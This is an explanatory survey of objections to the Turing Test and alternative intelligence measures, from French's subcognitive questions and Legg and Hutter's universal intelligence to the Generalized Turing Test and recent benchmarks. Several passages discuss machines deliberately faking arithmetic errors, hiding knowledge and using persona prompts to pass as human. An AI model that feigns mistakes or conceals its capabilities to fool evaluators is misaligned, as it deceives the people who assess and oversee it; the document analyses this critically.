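But Hayes and Ford's objection applies even more strongly. Members who do not know that a machine is present have little reason to look for one, so their failure to notice it is weak evidence that they could not. The test is better at showing that a system's work meets the community's standards. That would not require deceiving the members, since they could judge a proof just as well if they knew that a machine had written it. Pantsar wants to hide the machine's identity because some people would refuse to call any machine intelligent, however good its work.

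Pantsar had no plans to run the test, and acknowledged that placing a disguised machine among people for years raises ethical questions and could damage the community's trust. The test also relies on members not suspecting one another of being machines, which is less likely now that so many people have used a chatbot.

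## Human traits that the test rewards

Even a perfectly careful interrogator is looking for the human, not for the more intelligent witness. A machine therefore gains from anything that makes it seem human, including bad spelling, and loses from anything that makes it seem like a machine, including exceptional skill. The human-likeness objection starts from this fact and has three premises:

1. The test rewards whatever makes a witness resemble a person.
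2. Some of what makes a witness resemble a person is not intelligence.
3. Some intelligence does not resemble a person's.

If all three are true, an unintelligent machine can win games by copying human habits, and an intelligent one can lose because it lacks them.

The first premise needs a small correction, because interrogators reward resemblance to what they expect of a person, and those expectations may be wrong. For example, judges mistook Cynthia Clay's knowledge of Shakespeare for a computer's. This makes the objection slightly stronger, since a machine may gain by showing a habit that interrogators expect but real people don't have.

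Interrogators' explanations support the second premise. In an earlier version of their study, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen sorted the reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts. The categories include slang, lower-case letters, relaxed typing and the length of replies, as well as a hunch. Intelligent people write in all of these styles, so switching to lower case does not make a machine more intelligent. In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues tested how well 37 AI systems imitated people in language and vision tasks, and found that this ability barely correlated with standard measures of performance. Many of those systems did only one job, such as captioning pictures, so the result is weaker evidence about conversation than about imitation in general.

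Hardly anyone disputes the third premise. Edmonds and Gershenson mention an alien whose language we do not know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that any two intelligent beings could probably converse through good enough translators, but an alien that spoke through a translator would still not pass for a human. The Encyclopedia also describes a machine that refuses to lie on moral grounds, which an interrogator could expose by asking whether it is a machine.

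### The seagull test

*Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) illustrates the objection with a story about a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals anyone knows. Two philosophers there try to define flying. Moving through the air isn't enough, because a thrown pebble does that, and neither is staying up, because clouds and balloons do. Having wings and feathers isn't enough either, because penguins have both but can't fly.

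The philosophers give up on defining flight and agree on a test. They watch two radar screens, one tracking a real seagull and the other a supposed flying machine, and may run any experiment they like. If they can never tell which is which, they certify that the machine can fly; otherwise, they draw no conclusion.

French compares the Turing Test to an imaginary test for flight, invented by philosophers, that detects only flight "as practiced by a Nordic seagull". Bullets and soap bubbles fail it, as they should, but so do helicopters, jet aeroplanes, bats, hummingbirds and perhaps even seagulls from elsewhere. French thinks that Turing's game likewise tests for intelligence as practised by a human being.

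The story supports only half of the objection, because anything that passes the seagull test can fly. French agreed with Turing that any machine able to pass the Turing Test would be intelligent. He complained that hardly any machine could pass, so researchers would learn almost nothing from the test about the machines that failed. Islanders who relied on the seagull test would reject every aeroplane they built, however well it flew. French thought that researchers might need a theory of intelligence more than a test of it, and that such a theory would have to deal with abilities such as learning new concepts and making analogies.

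The seagull test differs from the Turing Test in that a helicopter cannot decide to fly like a seagull, while an intelligent machine might study how people talk and imitate them. French therefore also had to show that study would not be enough to pass.

### Invented names and odd uses of objects

French called a question "subcognitive" if the answer reveals unconscious associations between a person's concepts. He allowed the interrogator to ask a sample of people such questions before the test. The interrogator then asks both witnesses the same questions and identifies the human as the one whose answers are closer to the sample's average.

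His first example uses reaction times. People recognise "butter" as a word more quickly if they have just seen "bread" than if they have just seen "dog". The interrogator could measure many such differences the day before the test and look for the same pattern in the witnesses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this probably would not work, because Turing's set-up is meant to hide irrelevant differences. If it still revealed reaction times, the experimenter could change it to hide them.

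French expected critics to call that test unfair, so he offered questions that look more like ordinary ones. The interrogator asks for ratings from 0 to 10:

- "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal
- "Flugblogs" as the name of air-filled bags worn on the feet for walking on water
- "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear
- "Flugly" as the surname of a glamorous film star

"Flugblogs" and "Flugly" are invented words, so nobody can look them up. French suggests that "Flugblogs" is a bad name for a cereal because it brings to mind "ugly", "ugh", "blob" and "bog". "Flugly" also contains "ugly", but it suits a teddy bear because it sounds like "snugly" and "cuddly" and recalls the Ugly Duckling. Most people could rate the names without being able to explain their ratings.

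In another version, people rate how well one familiar thing would serve as another, such as pens as weapons, grand pianos as wheelbarrows or dry leaves as hiding places. Anyone who played in a pile of dry leaves as a child will see the connection to hiding, though no definition of dry leaves mentions it. French rated dry leaves about 4 out of 10 as hiding places.

French concluded that only a being that had experienced the world as people do could answer such questions as people do. Programmers could enter some of the associations by hand, but there are far too many to list, and anyone can invent a new word. The associations also depend on the body. French imagined a person exactly like us except for having eyes on their knees. This person would experience cycling, crawling and wearing long trousers so differently that their associations would differ too, and an interrogator could detect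 this by text alone. In *Peeking Behind the Screen* (2000), he wrote that only a "physical, social and behavioural carbon copy of ourselves" could pass.

Human answers are less uniform than French assumed. The Encyclopedia reports that one author thinks "Flugly" a terrible name for a teddy bear, because students at the author's college used the similar word "fugly". It adds that children might love a cereal called Flugblogs, and that the rating for a grand piano depends on whether it has wheels. These disagreements make single questions unreliable, but French wanted fifty to a hundred questions, so individual oddities would matter less in the total.

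### What a machine can learn from text

In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, the computer scientist Turney (2001) agreed that the test was too strong but thought French had given the wrong reason. Turney argued that people's writing contains traces of their associations, so a program can find them by counting words. Turney's program used a search engine covering about 350 million web pages. For each use of "Flugly", it calculated how often a capitalised word beginning with "Flu" appeared near the relevant noun, and converted the results to a scale from 1 to 10.

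| "Flugly" as the name of | Pages with a "Flu" word nearby | Program's rating |
|---|---|---|
| a glamorous film star | 1 of 12,216 | 1 |
| an accountant in a comedy film | 4 of 21,682 | 2 |
| a teddy bear | 421 of 508,833 | 10 |

This is the order French expected, but the method is crude. The only match for the film star came from a page about a milk advertisement, which contained the word "Fluid". French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, pointed out that the program would also give "Fluviana", a plausible name for an actress, the same rating as "Flugly". When they tried the program on other questions, it gave "slimeballs" about the same low rating as "kangaroos" as a description of lawyers, while 26 students thought "slimeballs" was one of the best matches. It also chose "John" as the best of twenty names for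 a mother.

French and Labiouse added that a better program would not help. A clever interrogator could expose almost any machine by trying her questions on it beforehand and keeping only those it got wrong. But she could use the same method to make any person look unlike the average, because everyone has some unusual associations. So a machine that failed such a test might differ from the average person no more than many people do.

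French later became less sure that machines could not answer these questions. In *Dusting Off the Turing Test* (2012), he asked readers to press their palms together with the middle fingers folded down, then try to separate each of the other pairs. The ring fingers won't separate. A computer has no fingers, but French realised that somebody would probably describe the result online, where a program could find it. He thought a machine with recordings of enough human lives might build associations similar enough to ours to pass. But in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, from the same year, he was still convinced that no machine would pass in the foreseeable future, because there would always be another odd fact about bodies or minds to ask about.

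Language models have since passed three-party tests without having lived a human life, so his prediction was wrong for the questions that interrogators usually ask. His own test is harder, but its scoring rule has a weakness that favours such models. Suppose people's ratings typically differ from the average by two points, and a machine's by one. Over fifty questions, the machine will almost certainly be closer to the average than the human witness, so the interrogator will pick it as the human.

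In *Modeling the Human Lexicon under Temperature Variations*, Rodriguez, Candito and Huyghe (2026) gave three language models 490 words, a hundred times each, and compared the first word of each reply with the first words given by about a hundred people. In response to "beach", the people gave 30 different answers, and 47% said "sand". Qwen, the largest of the models, said "sand" every time. Rodriguez and colleagues compare Qwen to a single "prototypical" person, because its answers were highly typical but hardly varied. An interrogator who asked once would see nothing strange in "sand", since the lack of variety would show only over many games. The two smaller models varied more but gave less typical answers, which would make them easier to catch by French's rule.

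Other studies have found differences between people and language models that an interrogator might use. *The truth is no diaper* (2025) reports that language models hardly ever respond to an emotional word with its opposite, though people often do. An interrogator could try "truth", "love" and twenty similar words, and become suspicious if the witness never answered with an opposite such as "lie" or "hate". According to *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), word associations from language models predict how pleasant, exciting or concrete people find a word, but human associations predict this better.

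The differences seem largest in matters that depend on having a body, as French would have expected. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) found that models could learn from language alone much of what people know about emotions, but that their knowledge of sensation and movement was poor. Differences remain even as models have improved. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties that a word brings to mind. For abstract concepts, all 21 models showed a large and consistent difference from people in how much their answers drew on bodily, emotional and social experience.

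French was therefore right that these associations come from human life, and partly right that a machine without one would lack some of them. But he was wrong that a machine could get them only by living. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) describes models as "borrowing" from text that already contains the results of human experience. For example, if a child hides in the leaves and later writes about it, a model trained on the story can rate leaves as a hiding place. The borrowed associations are evidently good enough for ordinary conversation, and the judges in Zhang and colleagues' study could barely tell models from people by single word associations. An expert with a hundred well-chosen questions might still be much better at telling them apart.

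### A wrong sum after thirty seconds

French's questions might expose a machine for lacking something that people have, but a machine can also reveal itself by outperforming people. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the witness pauses for about 30 seconds before answering 105621.

The correct answer is 105721. The witness seems to have made a very human slip, forgetting to carry the 1 from the tens column and so getting 16 instead of 17 when adding the 9 and 7 in the hundreds column.

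Turing did not point out the error or say whether this witness was the machine, and he may have made the mistake himself. But later in the paper he considered the objection that an interrogator could expose a machine by its "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic. He replied that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes" to confuse the interrogator. The mistakes would have to be plausible, since an answer like 12 would seem less human than the correct one.

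A machine could do the sum almost instantly, but to pass it has to replace the right answer with a plausible wrong one and then wait. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) says that faking slow arithmetic and typing errors "clearly goes against the purpose of the test". Turing saw the same problem in reverse, since a man who pretended to be a machine would make "a very poor showing". His slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once, but nobody would conclude from this that he could not think.

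Getting better at arithmetic improves a machine's chances in the game only until it is about as good as a person. After that, it must hide any improvement or lose. It must also hide that it knows forty languages or can write a flawless essay in three seconds. The win rate therefore cannot rank machines that are more capable than people. If one machine can prove new theorems and another can barely do fractions, but both say they were never good at maths, they may win equally often.

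An interrogator also cannot tell whether a witness is hiding knowledge or lacks it. A machine might give the wrong answer 105621 because it knows the correct sum and is imitating a human mistake, which takes considerable skill, or because it adds badly, in which case it benefits from a fault. Eugene Goostman's character helped the program in this second way, by making its real ignorance look like a boy's.

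The need to hide things also affects what developers build. Legg and Hutter say that the most successful Loebner entrants concentrated on faking human weaknesses. In *Moving Beyond the Turing Test*, French asks whether anyone needs computers that misspell words or add incorrectly. He would prefer a machine that said it was a computer, asked him not to bother it with questions about falling off a bicycle, and then talked about romantic poetry. Such a machine might be very good to talk to, but it would fail the test every time. Experimenters who want a language model to pass often give it a persona prompt, a set of instructions on what kind of person to pretend to be. These can include how to type and what not to know.

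Experimenters could remove some of these penalties by giving the human witness a calculator, passing everyone's replies through the same spelling checker and delaying all replies by the same amount. This would extend Turing's use of a teleprinter to hide the witnesses' voices. French would object that nobody can completely separate human peculiarities from intelligence, because any good test should include questions about analogies and categories, and these also draw on unconscious associations. He is probably right, but a partial separation would still be worthwhile. Correcting the spelling would at least stop interrogators from basing their decisions on typing errors.

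### Turing's reply

Turing considered the objection that a machine might do something that ought to count as thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called it "a very strong one", but answered that if someone can build a machine that plays the game satisfactorily, "we need not be troubled by this objection".

Turing did not claim that everything that thinks can pass his test. This is a good reply to the objection that an intelligent machine need not pass, because it means that an honest machine or an alien that fails is not a counterexample. The island's philosophers could defend the seagull test in the same way against the example of helicopters, which fly but fail it, since they need only claim that any machine that passes can fly.

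But Turing's reply assumes that the machine passed because it was intelligent, and the second premise casts doubt on this. If interrogators chose the machine because it typed in lower case and got a sum wrong, the fact that it passed does not answer the objection that passing may not show intelligence. The seagull test avoids this problem because nothing can imitate a seagull's flight without flying.

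Both kinds of error make a pass weaker evidence. In the earlier example, 80% of intelligent machines and 8% of unintelligent ones would pass, so a pass multiplied the odds of intelligence by ten. Suppose that half of the intelligent machines that would have passed now fail because they are honest or too quick. Only 40% of intelligent machines then pass, and a pass multiplies the odds by five. If human mannerisms also allow 20% of unintelligent machines to pass, a pass multiplies the odds by only two. Wrongly failing intelligent machines therefore weakens even Turing's modest claim somewhat, although a pass still counts in a machine's favour. Mannerisms weaken the claim seriously when they allow many unintelligent machines to pass.

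### When resembling a person takes intelligence

Edmonds and Gershenson accept French's conclusion that the test checks for human intelligence, but they do not think this is a reason to reject the test. In their view, a pass would prove that somebody had created "a substantial intelligence, as impressive as human intelligence". They list some of the abilities that human social life requires, such as recognizing what kind of situation one is in, imagining being somebody else, and making oneself understood. A machine with all of these abilities would resemble a person in ways that take intelligence.

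This narrows the second premise without refuting it. Some human traits are habits and others are skills, and many replies contain both. Even the wrong sum could involve skill, if the machine chose it by working out what the interrogator would expect. French also thought that unconscious associations were more than a human quirk. He believed that any intelligence needs some network of overlapping concepts to make analogies, as when a starving person sees shoes as food, but he denied that the network has to be like ours.

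How well Edmonds and Gershenson's reply works depends on what the interrogator asks. They had a long test in mind, and in five minutes of small talk a machine may pass largely because of its style. But if the interrogator mentions that her dog died that morning and then jokes about it, the machine has to decide whether to laugh, and stylistic habits such as typing in lower case won't help it decide.

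## Whether general intelligence exists and how else to test it

Critics who object that the Turing Test measures human-likeness rather than general intelligence assume that general intelligence exists. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) defines it mathematically, without referring to people. Edmonds and Gershenson argue that general intelligence does not exist. If they are right, a test can only measure a particular kind of intelligence, and the human kind is a reasonable choice.

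### A score summed over every environment

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and earns a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, but an intelligent agent would change its guess if the coins turned out to be biased.

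Their formula adds up the agent's results over every environment *μ* in a set *E*:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*).

- *π* is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in the light of everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- *E* contains every environment that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
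- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the "reference machine".
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the resulting intelligence score.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Suppose that *E* contains only two environments. In the first, the agent chooses "up" or "down" and earns a reward whenever its choice differs from its previous one. The second is chess. This example uses invented complexities, including eight bits for chess, which would really need far more.

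| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Chess program's reward | Simple learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternation | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Chess | 8 bits | 1/256 | 1 | 0.1 |

The chess program scores 1/256, or about 0.004. The simple learner scores 0.9/8 + 0.1/256, or about 0.113, nearly thirty times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a program that only keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards, because that program can pick up simple patterns almost anywhere.

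They could not weight every environment equally, because there are infinitely many. They give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the evidence is the best. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58.

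*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports this attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on its results in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. Excelling at complicated tasks would therefore barely raise an agent's score, which is a drawback in a measure meant to cover superintelligence.

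### The choice of reference machine

Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding *K*(*μ*) requires knowing which of the shorter programs eventually produce the description of *μ*, and the halting problem means that no general method can determine this. A search can therefore only converge on the shortest description in the limit. Legg and Veness (2011) call the measure "only asymptotically computable" in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

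A practical test can use a different measure of complexity that also counts how long a program takes to run. José Hernández-Orallo did this in the C-Test, which asks people or machines to continue series of letters such as "abbcccdddde". Legg and Hutter considered its definition of intelligence the only formal one that had produced a usable test, but objected that the test's questions do not change in response to the answers.

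The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem than the calculation. In the example, a machine with the rules of chess built in might describe chess in 3 bits and alternation in 8, which swaps their weights. The chess program then scores 0.125 and the simple learner about 0.016, so the chess program is rated almost eight times as intelligent as the learner, although it plays no differently than before.

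Legg and Hutter knew that *K* depends on the machine, but replied that changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to *K*, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. This reply works for measuring the complexity of a long text, but in the intelligence formula, ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any behaviour a program can carry out, even doing nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Such a machine puts most of the weight on an environment where any departure from the favoured behaviour leads to zero reward forever. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on one machine, can score close to the lowest possible on another.

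They call such machines unnatural, but nobody has satisfactorily defined a natural one. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. The formula defines a general intelligence only after someone has decided which environments count most. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats AIXI as the best understood formal limit of what machines could achieve.

### No Free Lunch

Edmonds and Gershenson say that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". They base this claim on the No Free Lunch theorems, which the mathematician David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s.

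*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows by counting that if every possible set of answers to a list of questions is equally likely, seeing some of the answers doesn't help a learner guess the rest. Suppose there are *n* questions, each with *k* possible answers, and the learner has seen the correct answers to *m* of them. Exactly *k*^(*n*−*m*) complete sets of answers fit what it has seen. For any question it has not seen, each of the *k* answers is correct in *k*^(*n*−*m*−1) of those sets, so each has a 1/*k* chance of being correct.

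If each of four kinds of mushroom is either edible or poisonous, there are 2⁴ = 16 possibilities. Someone who has safely eaten three kinds can rule out all but two, and the fourth kind is edible in one and poisonous in the other. A learner that predicts the pattern will continue and one that predicts it will break are each right in one of these two cases. Wolpert proved in 1996 that all learners have the same average accuracy on unseen examples, which is 50% for yes-or-no problems. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) describes a matching result by Wolpert and William Macready for programs that search for the best solution to a problem.

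Edmonds and Gershenson infer that every learner has "blind spots" where another, possibly simpler, learner would do better. They see no single scale on which people rank highest; rats, for example, can beat people at mazes. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) similarly concludes that any claim of general learning assumes a particular range of tasks.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting applies to learning from experience which patterns to trust, because past problems give no information about the next one if every sequence of problems is equally likely. They imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed response to each of 19 situations. Each situation has 19 possible responses, only one of which is right. After three days in three different situations, every survivor has the right response to all three. But if the first generation contained every combination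 equally often, only one survivor in 19 will get a fourth situation right, the same proportion as before any natural selection.

### The world is not an average of all possible worlds

The theorems are correct, but they average over all possible problems equally. Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that this kind of result holds for a set of equally likely search problems if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that if the set contains a problem, it also contains every problem made by shuffling which result belongs to which option.

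Suppose the task is to find the highest point on a map. Under the condition, a set that includes a map of a smooth hill must also include maps with the same heights scattered at random. Walking upwards is a good method on the hill, but on the scattered maps nearby heights give no clue about where to go next. Real landscapes are mostly like the smooth hill, and Igel and Toussaint report that sets of practical problems are unlikely to meet the condition.

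*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar argument about learning from data. Hardly any random data can be compressed. Among strings of a given length, at most one in 512 has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself. Real data are much more compressible. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the correct answers in several datasets by far more than would be expected by chance.

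They also turned tables of data, such as airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still learned, although the tables had nothing like the spatial structure of a photograph. Even untrained language models favoured simple sequences. If real-world problems tend to have simple structure and a learner favours simple solutions, that learner can do well at many unrelated tasks.

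Researchers tend to collect data in which they expect to find a pattern, so the datasets are not a fair sample of all the problems in the world. But the same is true of the problems people want machines to solve.

This does not explain why anyone should expect simplicity. Ebtekar and colleagues propose favouring whatever a short program could produce given all the information one already has. They prove that another method can predict better only to the extent that it already contains information about the answers. Like AIXI, the ideal predictor cannot be computed, but it gives a sense in which one way of learning can be best without being best at everything.

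Edmonds and Gershenson are right that nothing can be intelligent in every possible environment, and that any score depends on which environments count. But general intelligence could still exist in the ordinary sense of an ability to reach goals across a wide range of tasks. Similarly, the winner of a decathlon may lose the 100 metres to a sprinter and still have general athletic ability.

### Removing the human judge

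Hernández-Orallo (2020) argues in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* that evaluation should remove people from both of their roles in Turing's game, as the example to imitate and as the judge.

Using people as the standard puts a ceiling on the score, because nothing can be more human than a human. Letting the score run higher doesn't solve this. One program reached the maximum of 999,990 points at *Pac-Man*, nearly four times the best human score of 266,330, but the game's designers could have awarded points however they liked, so the ratio means little. Hernández-Orallo prefers tasks such as predicting brain cancer, where a prediction is judged by whether the patient develops the disease within, say, five years, regardless of what the doctors thought.

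Human judges also struggle when checking an answer takes as much thought as producing it. Anyone can see whether a robot has got out of a maze. Judging the translation of a poem is much harder, and different people will disagree. Hernández-Orallo expects these problems to get worse as machines take on harder tasks, and proposes two kinds of test with a machine in charge:

- In "Turing testing", a machine questions a real example and an imitator and learns from its mistakes how to tell them apart.
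- In "adversarial testing", there is nothing to imitate. The machine looks for the questions that reveal most about what the other machine can do.

The most revealing questions are neither easy nor hopeless. If a machine has a probability *p* of answering correctly, the result provides on average

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits of information. This is a full bit when *p* is 0.5 but only 0.08 bits when *p* is 0.99. A good interrogator does something similar by instinct. Someone asked the language model GPT-3 who was president of the United States in 1600, and it named Queen Elizabeth I. A tester that had seen the model answer ordinary history questions would learn more from an odd one like this than from another ordinary one.

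Adversarial testing keeps the adaptive questioning of the Turing Test but does not require the machine to pretend to be human. Its weak point is the tester. Hernández-Orallo leaves open whether a machine that does not think can reliably judge one that does, though he notes that people can recognise a good musician without being able to play. The tester also needs a scale of difficulty that does not come from people. Such scales exist for mazes and series of letters, but it is hard to see what one would look like for a conversation about grief. A tester that learned from people's ratings would make the test depend on human judgement again.

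Hernández-Orallo's later proposals move away from a single score. His *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* separates 14 abilities that a system may have in any combination. According to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an announcement from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, he and six co-authors now want evaluators to ask whether a system suits a particular role, whether working with it makes people more capable, and whether its use benefits society. These questions are useful, but the answers depend on how people use a machine as well as on how intelligent it is.

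### Machines that imitate one another

Mitropolsky and colleagues keep the imitation and remove the humans. In their Generalized Turing Test, any two agents *A* and *B* can play. A copy of *B* acts as the interrogator and questions a single witness. Half the time the witness is another copy of *B*, and half the time it is *A* with instructions to imitate *B*. Let *p*(*A*, *B*) be the probability that the interrogator is right. Then *A* passes against *B*, written *A* ≥ *B*, if

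*p*(*A*, *B*) ≤ 1/2 + *ε*,

where *ε* is a small margin above chance. If *A* can pass for *B* but *B* cannot pass for *A*, then *A* ranks strictly higher. The outcome is a relation between two agents, not a property of one.

A ranking should be transitive, so that if *A* ≥ *B* and *B* ≥ *C*, then *A* ≥ *C*. This may seem obvious, because *A* could pass for *C* by doing whatever *B* does. But *A* has only shown that it can fool *B*, and *C* may ask questions that would never occur to *B*. Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that the chain holds if *B*, when acting as interrogator, sometimes tells the witness to imitate *C* and then questions it as *C* would. If *B* does this with probability *ζ*, then *A* passes against *C* with the margin

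*ε* = *α*/*ζ* + *β* + *γ* + *δ*.

Here *α* and *β* are the margins in the two original tests, *γ* allows for differences between *B*'s questioning and *C*'s, and *δ* is the chance that *A* does worse when imitating *C* directly than when imitating *B* imitating *C*. Suppose *α* and *β* are each 0.02, and *γ* and *δ* are each 0.01. If *ζ* is 0.5, the margin is 0.08, so *C* would be right at most 58% of the time. If *ζ* is 0.05, the limit rises to 94%, which guarantees very little.

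Nine language models played 2,160 games of the test. Each model received a fooling score, the share of games in which it passed for another model, and a detecting score, its accuracy as interrogator. The overall score is the average of the two. The last column ranks the nine models against one another on an independent index of benchmark results.

| Model | Fooling | Detecting | Overall | Benchmark rank |
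|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.727 | 0.810 | 0.769 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.721 | 0.772 | 0.747 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.907 | 0.550 | 0.729 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.708 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.745 | 0.568 | 0.656 | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.565 | 0.578 | 0.571 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 0.495 | 0.448 | 0.471 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.454 | 8 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.380 | 0.510 | 0.445 | 9 |

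The two rankings differ only by two swaps between neighbours, which gives a rank correlation of about 0.97. This is striking for a test without set questions, and it suggests that skill at imitation is closely related to other abilities. The average conceals some large differences, though. GPT-5.4 was by far the best imitator but hardly better than chance at spotting imitations.

The relation between pairs was less orderly, and with *ε* set to zero it was transitive in just under 60% of cases. Some of the failures of transitivity may be noise, because each pair's estimate comes from only 50 to 80 games. With 50 games, an estimate near chance is typically off by about seven percentage points.

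Allowing more questions helped when the interrogator was good. Claude Opus recognised Gemini's imitation of it in 40% of games after one question and in 90% after three or more. Ministral, a much smaller model, rarely caught Gemini regardless of the number of questions allowed.

Taking people out of the test does not remove the problem of likeness. Among the games whose questions Mitropolsky and colleagues could classify, 88.5% included at least one question about the witness's identity, style or habits, and only 7.2% used only substantive questions. A model can therefore lose for not sounding enough like Claude, just as a machine in Turing's game can lose for not sounding enough like a person. When the instructions ruled out such questions, most results stayed about the same, but some changed, especially with Claude Opus as interrogator. This means style explains part of the ranking, but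 evidently not all of it.

A simple program can also exploit the definition. Suppose *B* does nothing except ask for a password that every copy of *B* has stored. No other agent can pass for *B*, however intelligent it is. Mitropolsky and colleagues deal with this by letting *A* question a copy of *B* beforehand, so that *A* can ask for the password. But a program that answered every challenge with a fresh code, calculated from a secret key, would defeat this solution too. The test seems to rank language models sensibly because they have so much in common, and using it on agents that don't would be risky.

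### Exams, paid work and proofs

Most developers measure capability more directly, by setting tasks and marking the results. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, is a static benchmark of expert-level questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in their January 2025 paper of the same name, the best model answered 8% of the questions correctly. Anthropic's November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

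A machine can show knowledge on the exam that it would have to hide in a Turing Test, since no ordinary person could answer most of the questions. But the exam has no follow-up questions like those an interrogator can ask, so a lucky guess gets the same mark as an answer based on understanding.

The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and the score is the percentage of projects on which evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as a human professional's. People still provide the standard, but the agent does not have to resemble them. *Remote Labor Index*, published by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, reported a top score of 2.5%. Anthropic's announcement lists scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

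The index scores the finished work, so it does not show how the agent would deal with a client who described the job badly, changed their mind halfway through or took offence at a question. A freelancer has to cope with all of these, which requires adapting to a particular person. Edmonds and Gershenson thought this kind of adaptation was what made the Turing Test difficult.

The same model got the highest of these scores on both the exam and the paid projects. This supports the reply to the No Free Lunch argument, since a single learner can evidently do well at very different tasks. Edmonds and Gershenson could answer that people set all these tasks, so the model may be general only across the kinds of problem that interest people.

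Mathematical problems can test machine intelligence without a human standard. In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the possible shapes of four-dimensional spaces. GeekRadar's article *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* reports that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A month earlier, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song had published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".

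Results like these avoid most of the faults of a human judge. Nobody can memorise the answer to an open problem, and charm or bad spelling makes no difference to a proof checker. Hernández-Orallo gives theorems as an example of problems whose answers are easier to check than to find.

But Deep Blue was also better than any person at something difficult, and it could only play chess. A proof alone does not show whether the machine that found it can do anything else, such as explaining the idea to a student, noticing which step confused her and trying a different example. Turing's viva voce would test this, because the examiner could say that she was lost and see what the machine did next.

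## Experiments with language models

Before language models, no program could keep up an unrestricted conversation for long, so the Turing Test was mostly discussed by philosophers and staged in contests. Researchers can now run it as an experiment. In some studies judges almost always identify the machine, while in others they pick the machine as the human more often than they pick the real person. The results depend on the model, its instructions, the people it competes with, and whether the judges can ask questions.

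### GPT-4 against one witness and two

In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, each interrogator spent five minutes with a single witness. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%. The title slightly overstates the result, because someone who met people and GPT-4 equally often and judged them at these rates would be right 56.5% of the time, the average of 67% for people and 46% for GPT-4. When the experimenters repeated the test with students, GPT-4o reached 77%.

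By contrast, interrogators in three-party tests of similar models usually identified the machine. In 2025, Temtsin and colleagues had interrogators question GPT-4-Turbo and a person without a time limit, and nearly all identified the machine. Jones and Bergen cite this experiment and one other three-party test of an older model, and report that interrogators detected the machine more than 90% of the time.

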